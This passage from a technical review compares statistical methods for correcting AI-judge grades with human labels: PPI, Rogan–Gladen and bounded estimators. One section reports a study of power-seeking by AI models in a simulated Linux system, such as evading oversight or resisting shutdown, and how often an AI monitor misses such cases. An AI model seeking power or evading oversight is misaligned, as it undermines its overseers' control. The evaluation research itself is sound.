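items. In one of Kim's examples, the target is 200 labels and ρ² is 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 items, people need to label 65 of them. If it grades only 400, they need to label about 92. No amount of judging brings the number below m(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) condenses this into a rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about ρ², so a judge that accounts for half of the variation in human labels halves the number needed.

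The same formula applies to comparing two models with true scores of 0.60 and 0.63. To detect the gap 80% of the time, PPI with the best weight and 10,000 judge-only grades per model would require about 2,900 human labels per model instead of 4,100. With unlimited judge grades, it would require about 2,500. At the lawyers' rate, 2,900 labels cost about $46,000, and 4,100 cost about $65,000.

A judge may be more reliable on some kinds of items than on others, and people should label more of the items it judges poorly. Kim works through a test with 500 items on which ρ² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3. The fewest labels that match the precision of 200 human labels without the judge are 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The saving reached 12.9% in Kim's most uneven case. The evaluator must weight the labels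 to account for the unequal sampling.

Arawjo recommends estimating the effective sample size before a study begins. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to be worth the effort if ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the running example has a ρ² just under 0.4.

### Intervals and tests

The evaluator can estimate the standard error from the grades and labels themselves:

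standard error = √[ λ²·Var(G)/N + Var(H − λG)/n ].

Var(G) is estimated from the judge-graded items, and Var(H − λG) from the calibration set. Intervals and tests are then calculated as they are for raw scores, but with the corrected score or difference and this standard error. The corrected interval includes uncertainty about the judge's bias, which an interval around the raw judge score leaves out.

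Some common statistical tests compare ranks instead of averages. PPI has to be adapted for these tests, because it corrects averages taken item by item and an item's rank depends on all the other items. Arawjo restated four rank-based tests in a form that PPI can correct, and built corrected versions of nine common tests in all. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference and a mix of judge biases and noise, the corrected tests kept their false-positive rates close to the intended 5%, while the same tests on raw judge scores often did not.

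### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the evaluator can correct the difference between them directly. For each item, H becomes the human label for model A's output minus the label for model B's, and G becomes the same difference between the judge's grades. All the formulas above apply, with ρ as the correlation between H and G. Any leniency the judge shows equally to both outputs on an item drops out of G, and the calibration set corrects for the rest. As Arawjo stresses, people must label both models' outputs on every calibration item, because H requires both labels.

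The table below continues the paired version of the running example, with the same true gap of 0.03 and the same assumed correlations. People label both outputs on 200 items.

| Method | Expected gap | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.030 | 0.034 | 14% |
| Plain PPI (λ = 1) | 0.030 | 0.040 | 12% |
| PPI with the best weight (λ = 0.39) | 0.030 | 0.030 | 17% |
| Raw judge scores | 0.018 | 0.006 | 85% |

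The judge helps less when comparing two models than it did when estimating a single score. The difference includes the judge's errors on both models, while much of the variation in human labels cancels out, so ρ² falls from 0.385 to about 0.24. Plain PPI now does worse than using the human labels alone.

Raw scores have far more power in this table, but only because the judge errs equally on both models. If the judge were 4 points more generous to the weaker model, as in the previous section's example, the raw gap would favour that model, while the corrected gap would still centre on 0.03. An evaluator who can't rule out such a difference has to accept the lower power of corrected scores or pay for more labels.

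Arawjo illustrates the danger with simulated data. A student adds style rules to an AI tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews, and an AI judge scores the old and new versions on 60 sessions, out of 25 points. The new version is truly better by 1.5 points, but it also writes shorter answers, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. On the judge's raw scores, the new version is 0.08 points behind, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the student would conclude that the rules made no difference. After the student labels both versions on 15 sessions, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The student did not need to suspect that length was the problem, because PPI measures the judge's total error, whatever the cause.

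### Win rates and rankings

A win rate is an average of ones and zeros, so PPI applies to it without change. The earlier judge turns a true win rate of 0.70 into a raw rate of 0.62. On average, the calibration set would show that the raw rate for model A is 8 percentage points too low, and the correction would add them back.

Chen and colleagues tested this correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models in 414 to 494 contests per opponent. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. The evaluation used a random 10% of the human votes, and the researchers treated the win rate from all the votes as the truth. Over 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected judge's 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent. The corrected intervals, computed with PPI++, contained it about 90%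 of the time in all six. But they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, and by the standard formula, the same 41 to 49 human votes would probably have given intervals no wider without a judge.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends PPI to many models at once. It corrects each model's score as above and also estimates the correlations between the errors in the scores, which arise when all the models answer the same items. An evaluator can then calculate the standard error of the difference between any two models' scores. The intervals also have to be wider when there are more models, because the chance that at least one interval misses the true score grows. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the models. With 20 models, each interval then extends 3.02 standard errors in either direction instead of 1.96. Boyeau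 and colleagues treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap.

Arena websites usually don't have every model face every other on the same prompts, so they rank models with the Bradley–Terry model, which chess federations also use to rate players. It gives each model a strength, ζ, and assumes that

probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^(ζA − ζB)).

If B's strength exceeds A's by 0.4, for example, B should win about 60% of their contests. Only differences in strength matter, so one model's strength is set at zero. The usual method finds the strengths that best predict the votes by minimizing a loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities depart from the actual results. Boyeau and colleagues apply the correction to the loss instead of to a score:

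corrected loss = (loss on n human votes) + λ × (loss on N judge votes − loss on the judge's votes in the same n contests).

This has the same structure as the formula for an average. If the judge favours models that write long answers, that bias appears in both sets of judge votes and cancels in expectation.

One test of the method used 16,000 Chatbot Arena contests among 20 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and most of the human votes hidden. The corrected rankings were closer to the ranking from all the human votes than rankings from the visible votes alone were, and the effective sample size was 20% to 25% larger.

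### What PPI guarantees

The PPI estimate of a score, a difference or a win rate is unbiased at every sample size if λ is fixed without looking at the labels. An evaluator can do this by using plain PPI or by taking λ from an earlier study. The Bradley–Terry version has a slightly weaker guarantee. Its loss is unbiased for any fixed λ, but the strengths that minimize it are only guaranteed to approach the right values as the samples grow.

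Most evaluators estimate λ from the same calibration set that they use for the correction. This gives the corrected estimate a small bias, which shrinks faster than the standard error as labels accumulate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that as n and N grow, the corrected estimate becomes as precise as if the evaluator had known the best λ in advance, and therefore at least as precise as human labels alone. They also prove that the coverage of a 95% interval approaches 95% in the same limit. With a few dozen labels, however, the estimated λ can be far off, and the corrected estimate can be worse than the human average.

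The correction depends on how the evaluator builds the calibration set. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the intervals may be invalid if the labelled items are not a random sample or come from a different population than the items the judge grades. The evaluator must also keep the calibration set separate from any data used to improve the judge. If someone reads the judge's mistakes on the calibration items and rewrites its instructions to fix them, the judge will do better on those items than on others, and the correction will understate its errors. Arawjo compares this to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant, and advises tuning the judge on a separate set of labelled items.

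The measured bias is also specific to the model evaluated. A new model makes different mistakes in different proportions, so an evaluator who wants the same guarantee for its score needs people to label a sample of its outputs too. At the lawyers' rate, 200 labels per model would cost about $32,000 for ten models, plus $3,200 for every later version.

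## The case for measuring the judge's error rates and reusing them

A judge's bias differs from model to model because models differ in how often their outputs are correct. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity may stay the same across models. If they do, an evaluator can measure them once and use them to correct every later model's score without new human labels.

### A correction from disease screening

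Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI judges existed. They wanted to know what share of a population had a disease, but the available tests made mistakes. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave the necessary adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by counting true and false positives, as this formula from the first section does:

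expected raw score = (1 − q0) + J·θ.

Subtracting (1 − q0) from both sides and dividing by J gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (raw score + q0 − 1) / J.

The subtraction removes the passes that the judge would give even if every output were incorrect. Dividing by J restores the differences between models' scores that the judge's errors shrink. In the running example, the corrected score is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60. The same two rates lower a weak model's score from 0.42 to 0.20 and raise a strong model's from 0.84 to 0.90, so they correct the judge both when it is too generous and when it is too harsh.

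Correction changes a score most when the score is far from the point where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%, so its errors cancel out at a match rate of about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw match rate of about 20%, and correction changed it by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human had raw rates of 5% to 8%, and applying the formula to a raw rate of 5% gives about 2%.

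Correcting a raw score can give an impossible result. The judge in the running example should pass between 30% and 90% of outputs, whatever their quality. A raw score of 0.27 is below that range, and its corrected value is −0.05. This can happen by chance, or because the measured error rates are wrong for the outputs being scored. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalog. On the film data, the specificity estimate was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

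### Uncertainty from two samples

The corrected score inherits random error from the judged outputs and from the human labels used to measure the judge. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that counts both. If people have labelled n1 correct outputs and n0 incorrect ones, and s is the raw score, then

standard error = (1/J) × √[ s(1 − s)/N + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/n1 ].

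The three terms are the uncertainties in the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, because otherwise a judge that made no mistakes on ten outputs would appear perfect. They add about two of each to the counts behind the raw score.

In the running example, a calibration set of 200 outputs contains about 120 correct ones and 80 incorrect ones:

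| Method | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates known exactly | 0.008 | about 3,850 |
| PPI with the best weight, 200 labels | 0.027 | about 320 |
| Human labels alone, 200 labels | 0.035 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates estimated from 200 labels | 0.044 | about 120 |

If the judge's error rates are already known, the correction removes the bias and keeps most of the precision of 10,000 judge grades. But when the rates have to be estimated from 200 new human labels, the corrected estimate is less precise than the average of those labels, because about 97% of its variance comes from uncertainty about the error rates.

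The interval itself is sound. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 200 calibration labels, and coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 true scores. In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, coverage was between 95% and 99% for the six models, and the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

They also propose choosing how many correct and incorrect outputs to label. The evaluator labels a small pilot set, for example ten of each kind, estimates the error rates and divides the remaining labels so that

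n0/n1 ≈ (1/s − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

For a model with a true score of 0.20, the rule assigns 141 of 200 labels to incorrect outputs and 59 to correct ones. This gives a standard error of 0.054, compared with 0.062 for an equal split. A random sample of that model's outputs, about 160 incorrect and 40 correct, would give a slightly lower standard error of 0.051, because the rule is an approximation for judges that rarely err. The rule is also hard to apply to new outputs, since nobody knows which are correct until people have labelled them.

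Finer grading scales need more human labels. On a six-point scale, the evaluator has to invert the judge's full table of error probabilities, which contains 30 separate values. Lee and colleagues tried this with 200 calibration items on their simulated conference papers. The corrected number of "weak accepts" averaged about 264, compared with a true count of 250 and an uncorrected count of 312. The spread across their ten repetitions implies that a single corrected count would typically vary by about 37 papers.

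### Why fresh labels go further with PPI

The poor result with fresh labels has a simple explanation. Within the calibration set, the average judge grade equals (1 − q0) plus J times the average human label, if q0 and J are the values measured on that set. Substituting this into the correction gives

Rogan–Gladen estimate = (average H on n items) + (1/J) × (average G on N items − average G on n items).

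This is the PPI++ formula with a tuning weight of 1/J. In the running example, 1/J is 1.67 and the best weight is 0.63. For pass/fail grades, the best weight is at most 1 and 1/J is at least 1, so the Rogan–Gladen weight is further from the best than plain PPI's weight of 1. If the calibration set is drawn at random from the outputs being scored, the Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore less precise than plain PPI in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. Chen and colleagues prove this in a different way.

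It can still be more precise than human labels alone if 1/J is less than twice the best weight. With plentiful judge grades, this requires ρ² above 0.5, and the running example's ρ² is 0.385. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena contests met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for following instructions.

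Chen and colleagues compare the methods within one theory. The judge-only items show how often the judge passes outputs, and the calibration set shows what share of its passes and what share of its fails people would pass. An efficient method uses those shares to convert judge grades into expected human labels. For pass/fail grades, both PPI++ with the best weight and maximum likelihood do this. Maximum likelihood chooses the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed counts most probable. In large samples these two methods are equally precise, plain PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise.

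Their simulation used 2,000 outputs, true scores from 0.1 to 0.9, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. People labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs, and the simulation ran each setting 1,000 times. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate had considerable bias. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, its intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. J is then 0.2, so the correction multiplies the difference between the two judge averages by five. The large-sample formula predicts intervals about five times as wide at a true score of 0.5. Intervals are wider than this in small samples because the estimate of J can fall close to zero.

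The Chatbot Arena data gave a similar result. On a scale from 0 to 1, Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++.

These comparisons used a calibration set drawn at random from the outputs being scored. Chen and colleagues leave systematic differences between the two sets to future work, and the case for Rogan–Gladen depends on such differences.

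### Spreading the cost over many models

Suppose an evaluator has ten models to score, all with true scores near 0.60, and can pay for 2,000 human labels. With PPI, each model gets 200 labels and a standard error of 0.027. If the evaluator instead pools all 2,000 labels to measure the judge's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives each model a standard error of 0.016. Pooling is already slightly more precise with three models. Adding an eleventh model would take another 200 labels with PPI but none with pooling.

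Comparisons benefit even more. When two models share the same error rates, the subtraction of 1 − q0 cancels:

corrected gap = raw gap / J.

In the running example, dividing the raw gap of 0.018 by J gives the true gap of 0.03. The division scales the gap's random error by the same factor, so the test for a difference keeps the raw scores' 77% power, compared with about 12% for PPI with 200 labels per model. Uncertainty about J affects only the size of the reported gap, and with 2,000 pooled labels it adds an error of about 0.001.

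All these gains depend on the judge having the same error rates for every model. Fiedler points out that shared calibration can bias a comparison when those rates differ.

### When the mix of correct and incorrect outputs changes

Lee and colleagues expect a calibration set to differ from the outputs whose scores it is used to correct. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators collect them in advance and keep them, while new outputs arrive in batches of varying quality. Evaluators may also choose calibration items to show how the judge errs, which changes the share of correct outputs in the set.

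If half the outputs in a calibration set are correct and a new model's true score is 0.60, the judge from the running example passes 60% of the calibration set and 66% of the new outputs. Plain PPI adds the difference of 0.06 to the calibration set's human average of 0.50 and gets 0.56. The Rogan–Gladen correction first divides the difference by J = 0.6, so it adds 0.10 and gets the true score of 0.60. Its weight of 1/J is exactly right when the two sets differ only in their share of correct outputs, though it is too large when they come from the same population.

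Lee and colleagues simulated this shift with a true score of 0.50 and calibration sets in which between 25% and 75% of the items were correct. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. Under the same formula, plain PPI is off by as much as 0.10 in either direction.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) provides evidence for reusing a judge's measured error rates, although it proposes a competing method that translates the judge's scores into expected human labels. It compares that method with the Rogan–Gladen correction used by Lee and colleagues, on a test set where about 51% of outputs were correct. When 30% or 70% of the calibration outputs were correct, the competing method was off by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen correction's average bias stayed below 0.007. When the calibration and test sets had the same share of correct outputs, the competing method was more precise.

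Both results rely on this view's central assumption that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. Length, style and subject may affect single verdicts, but the average error rates on correct and incorrect outputs must be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption because evaluators use the same judge and instructions for both sets. That does not guarantee that the rates will match, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak model's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could break the assumption, and suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. Epidemiologists share this concern, and Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction.

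### Bounds and noisy estimates

Two variants try to make better use of imperfect knowledge of the judge's error rates. Both come from safety testing, where researchers usually count failures instead of successes, so from here on a label of 1 means a failure. Sensitivity is then the probability that the judge flags a real failure, and the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) is the probability that it flags a good output.

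In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use maximum likelihood but limit the judge's error rates to a plausible range. The range for each rate is a 75% credible interval computed from the human labels, so it narrows as labels accumulate. When there are few labels, these limits keep the method from fitting the data with implausibly low or high error rates.

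Limits on the judge's error rates reduce variance but can introduce bias if they exclude the true rates. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator assumes fixed values for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Wrong values cause a bias that more data does not remove, so using them improves estimates from small samples but worsens estimates from large ones. When 5% of outputs are failures, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

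On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the limits reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Applying the method separately to outputs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The analysis does not cover limits taken from the same labels used for estimation. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

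*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. The test calculates the share of outputs the judge would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the limit. It then lowers this threshold to allow for random error in the judge's flags and in its estimated error rates. With few human labels the allowance is large, so the judge must flag a smaller share of the model's outputs for the model to pass.

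Suppose the limit is 35% and a model's true failure rate is 25%. The judge from the running example flags 70% of failures and 10% of good outputs, so it would flag 31% of outputs from a model at the limit. With 200 human labels and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model at the limit, the allowance is about 4.6 percentage points, so a model passes if the judge flags less than 26.4% of its outputs. The model with the 25% failure rate passes about 69% of the time. It would almost always pass if the judge's error rates were known, and about 93% of the time in a test using only the 200 human labels.

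Feng and colleagues use the term "Oracle Gap" for the power lost by estimating the error rates instead of knowing them. In their experiments, tests based on PPI were usually more powerful than their own, but much less powerful than a test with known error rates. They defend their method as a way to diagnose and choose judges, but warn that its approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small.

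### Rare failures: a test for power-seeking

Safety evaluations often look for very rare behaviour, where small errors in the measured rates matter a great deal. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models control of a simulated Linux system and looked for power-seeking, defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what a task requires. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 of 2,800 task runs, or 1.8%.

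When nearly all runs are harmless, even a small false-alarm rate produces many of the flags. A rate of 1% would produce about 28 false flags, more than half the total. A rate of 1.8% would produce about 51 flags even if no model had sought power.

People reviewed all 51 flagged runs and overturned 11, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. An evaluator who instead measured this rate on 200 harmless runs from an earlier study would get very different answers by chance. The table assumes that the judge catches every real case:

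| False alarms in 200 harmless runs | Probability of this result | Corrected power-seeking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 36% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.3% |

Measuring the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 4,000 harmless runs, more than the whole evaluation contained. In the HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as their example, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive. Correction reduced this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people. An early study of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the test's specificity could have been from 98.8% to 99.8%. At the lower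 value, 1.2% of uninfected people would test positive, which is as high as the study's unweighted prevalence estimate.

In the power-seeking evaluation, reviewing every flagged run catches the judge's false alarms but not the cases it missed. To look for missed cases, Azarm and colleagues reviewed a random 51 of the 2,749 unflagged runs, then some more, and agreed with the judge on all of them.

The judge's verdicts therefore determined which runs people checked. Flagged runs make up half of the initial sample of 102 but less than 2% of all runs, so false alarms are heavily over-represented. Of the 62 harmless runs in the sample, the judge cleared 51, a specificity of 0.82. With that value, the correction gives a power-seeking rate of about −19%. Medical researchers call this selection problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive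 results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

Azarm and colleagues avoided the impossible result by assuming that all 2,749 unflagged runs were harmless. This assumption makes the sensitivity exactly 1 and gives a specificity of 2,749/2,760, or 0.996. The corrected overall rate is then 40/2,800, or 1.4%, which is the share of runs with a confirmed flag. They list the assumption among their limitations.

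Finding no power-seeking in a sample of 51 unflagged runs shows only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5.7% of all unflagged runs involved it. The judge could therefore have missed up to 157 cases, in which case the true rate would be as high as 7% and the judge's sensitivity as low as 20%. Showing that the judge catches at least half of the cases would take about 205 reviews of unflagged runs with no power-seeking found. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that statistical corrections for verification bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives, and Azarm and colleagues found none in their sample.

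They also ran a check in which they explicitly instructed a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore detect blatant cases, but it may miss subtle ones, particularly since the researchers had revised its instructions to make it flag less often.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates a sensitivity of about 20% for a judge monitoring an AI agent that handles customer transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations and raises no false alarms, the true problem rate is 50%. If it flags almost none, the true rate remains unknown.

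## The case for spending on human labels instead

Evaluators most need good measurements of new models that outperform the old ones. A judge's error rates, measured on older models' outputs, are hardest to trust for these new models, so an unbiased score requires fresh human labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can combine those labels with the judge's grades, but if using the judge only slightly reduces the number of labels needed, an evaluator may do better to drop the judge and pay for more labels.

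### An early attempt with automatic metrics

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tried to make human evaluation cheaper without biasing it. They collected about 10,000 crowdworker judgments of news summaries and answers to open questions, and combined these with automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words an output shares with a reference text.

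Chaganty and colleagues' estimator, the early form of PPI described above, cut costs by 7% to 13%, so 100 human judgments gave as precise an estimate as 108 to 115 would have without it. The savings were small partly because the metrics were weak. For one question-answering system, ROUGE's correlation with human judgment across answers was only 0.31. Bad answers reliably got low scores, but so did many good ones. Of the answers the researchers examined, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5.

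The human judgments were also noisy. Let γ be the variance between people judging the same output, divided by the variance in quality between outputs. Then

saving factor = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average judgment of many people. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric (ρ = 1) would only have doubled the value of each rating. Asking crowdworkers to correct the summary instead of rating it lowered γ to 0.36, which raises that ceiling to 3.8. But an edit cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15, and by the same formula one edit was worth only about 1.5 ratings.

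If human judgments have no noise, the saving factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), and halving the number of labels requires a correlation ρ of at least 0.71. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method has a lower variance than theirs in the worst case. Larger savings must therefore come from better metrics or less noisy human judgments. AI judges are much better graders than ROUGE, but Dorner and colleagues found that the savings are still limited when the evaluated model is strong.

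### The limit for strong models

With pass/fail grades, three numbers fully describe a judge and a model: the true score θ, the judge's sensitivity q1 and its specificity q0. The evaluator starts out knowing none of them. Each labelled output provides information about all three. From the judge-only outputs, the evaluator can estimate only the share that the judge passes. Many combinations of θ, q1 and q0 produce the same share, so no number of extra judge grades can replace the labels.

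As mentioned earlier, no unbiased method beats PPI with the best weight. Dorner and colleagues prove this using the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have with a given amount of data. The result holds for every combination of the three numbers, not only in the worst case, so n randomly chosen labels can never be worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels.

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with people is at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluated model's true score. Combining 100 human labels with the judge's grades then gives at most the precision of 200 human labels alone, however many outputs the judge grades.

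The condition compares the judge's mistakes in grading with the model's mistakes at its task. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes/no questions by answering the questions itself. Its agreement with the answer key then equals its own accuracy, and the condition means the judge is no better at the questions than the model it grades. With more than two options, agreement can be higher than the judge's accuracy, because a judge with the wrong answer still correctly fails a model that gives a different wrong answer.

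### Where the factor of two comes from

If a model has a true score of 0.90 and a judge agrees with people on 90% of its outputs, then out of 100 outputs, 10 are incorrect and the judge makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most useful if all 10 mistakes come from failing correct outputs. It then passes 80 outputs, all correct, and fails 20, half of which are correct.

This judge is always right when it passes an output but only half the time when it fails one. Human labels therefore have a variance of 0.25 among the 20% of outputs it fails and none among the rest, which leaves an average variance of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge, the variance of a human label is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The ratio is 1.8, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as 180 human labels alone.

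For any model whose judge makes as many mistakes as it does, all of them wrongful fails, the judge fails a share 2(1 − θ) of the outputs and the remaining variance is (1 − θ)/2. Therefore

saving factor = θ(1 − θ) / [(1 − θ)/2] = 2θ,

which corresponds to ρ² = (2θ − 1)/(2θ), or 0.44 in the example. The factor approaches 2 only as the model approaches perfection.

Other patterns of mistakes save less, even with the same agreement of 90%:

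| The judge's 10 mistakes in 100 outputs | Outputs passed | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correct outputs failed | 80 | 0.44 | 180 |
| 5 correct outputs failed, 5 incorrect ones passed | 90 | 0.20 | 125 |
| 10 incorrect outputs passed | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the last row the judge passes everything, so its grades carry no information.

The saving also shrinks as models improve, even if the judge stays the same. The judge from the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, gives these results with unlimited grades:

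| True score θ | Agreement | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 82% | 163 |
| 0.80 | 86% | 151 |
| 0.90 | 88% | 132 |
| 0.95 | 89% | 118 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 104 |

Agreement rises down the table while the saving falls. A strong model produces few incorrect outputs, and the judge's wrongful fails increasingly outnumber them.

The limit is tighter still when a new model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others. Suppose both answer yes/no questions and the judge uses its own answers as the key. Whenever the new model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer, so it marks all of the model's errors as correct. Every answer it marks wrong is right. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving factor is then at most 1.125. If the judge's accuracy is 80% and the model's is 90%, 100 human labels combined with the judge give about the same precision as 101 labels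 alone.

### High agreement with no saving

The judge in an earlier example passed a random 90% of a model's outputs and agreed with people on 82% of them, but did not reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. For instance, if a model's true score is 0.99 and the judge passes a random 99% of its outputs, the judge agrees with people on 98% of them and still saves no labels.

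Agreement is misleading here for the same reason that a weather forecaster in a desert can be right nearly every day by always predicting sun. Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging sensitivity and specificity instead, so that correct and incorrect outputs count equally. In terms of J, which is twice that average minus 1, they prove that for a judge better than chance

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J.

For the running example's judge and a model scoring 0.90, J is 0.6, so ρ² must be between 0.13 and 0.60, and it is actually 0.24. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were usually much closer to the lower bound than the upper. The lower bound also goes to zero as θ approaches 1, so even a high J doesn't guarantee a saving on a nearly perfect model.

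### Measurements on real models

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving factor, assuming unlimited judge grades, for models released in 2023 and 2024:

| Benchmark | Judge | Evaluated models | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 7B | Below 2, often well below, except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B |
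| MT-Bench, pairs of chatbot answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4, Claude v1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna 13B, Alpaca 13B and LLaMA 13B | Always below 2, sometimes close to it |

The factor stayed below 2 even in many cases that the theorem doesn't cover, such as GPT-4 grading the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark, even using the strongest model tested to grade the weakest saved less than half of the labels.

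These models are all old now, and the MMLU test differs from normal use of an AI judge. In that test, the judge answered the questions itself and marked a model's answer correct if the two matched. Grading was therefore exactly as hard as answering, which is the situation the theorem describes. A judge that reads the model's answer and looks for errors might do better.

The MT-Bench test is closer to practice, because GPT-4 compared two answers and the majority vote of human experts supplied the label. But the theorem is of little use for such comparisons when the models are evenly matched, because at a win rate of 0.50 its condition holds only if the judge agrees with people exactly half the time. The judge's accuracy limits the saving instead. If the judge's errors are evenly split, ρ² is (2 × agreement − 1)², so 80% agreement gives a saving factor of 1.56 and 85% gives 1.96. Halving the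 number of labels requires agreement of a little over 85%, and a tenfold saving requires about 97%.

The pass/fail format could also waste information, since a judge may be 95% sure of one verdict and 55% sure of another. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give graded scores. They first recalibrate the judge by replacing each score with the share of outputs at that score that people would pass. They then measure agreement as the average probability that the recalibrated scores assign to the human label. If this agreement is no higher than the model's true score, the saving factor from PPI is again at most 2. This version of the theorem covers only PPI, not every unbiased method.

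A test on MMLU used the probabilities that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to each answer as graded scores. These saved more labels than pass/fail grades in every case, but the factor by which they reduced the number of labels needed stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

### Ways around the limit

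The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than doing the task. For example, a judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts, whereas the model had to find the answer itself. Someone must write the reference answers, but the same answers can be used to grade many models.

Dorner and colleagues also mention training a specialised judge where data is plentiful, but such judges can go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers. They used answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. On these problems, every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, and retraining on newer answers helped in every case. Singh and colleagues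 had an answer key for their training data, but where people have to supply the labels, each retraining requires some of the human labelling that the judge was meant to avoid.

How much better the judge has to be follows from a more general version of the theorem. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, where ε is 1 or less, the saving factor is at most

2/ε.

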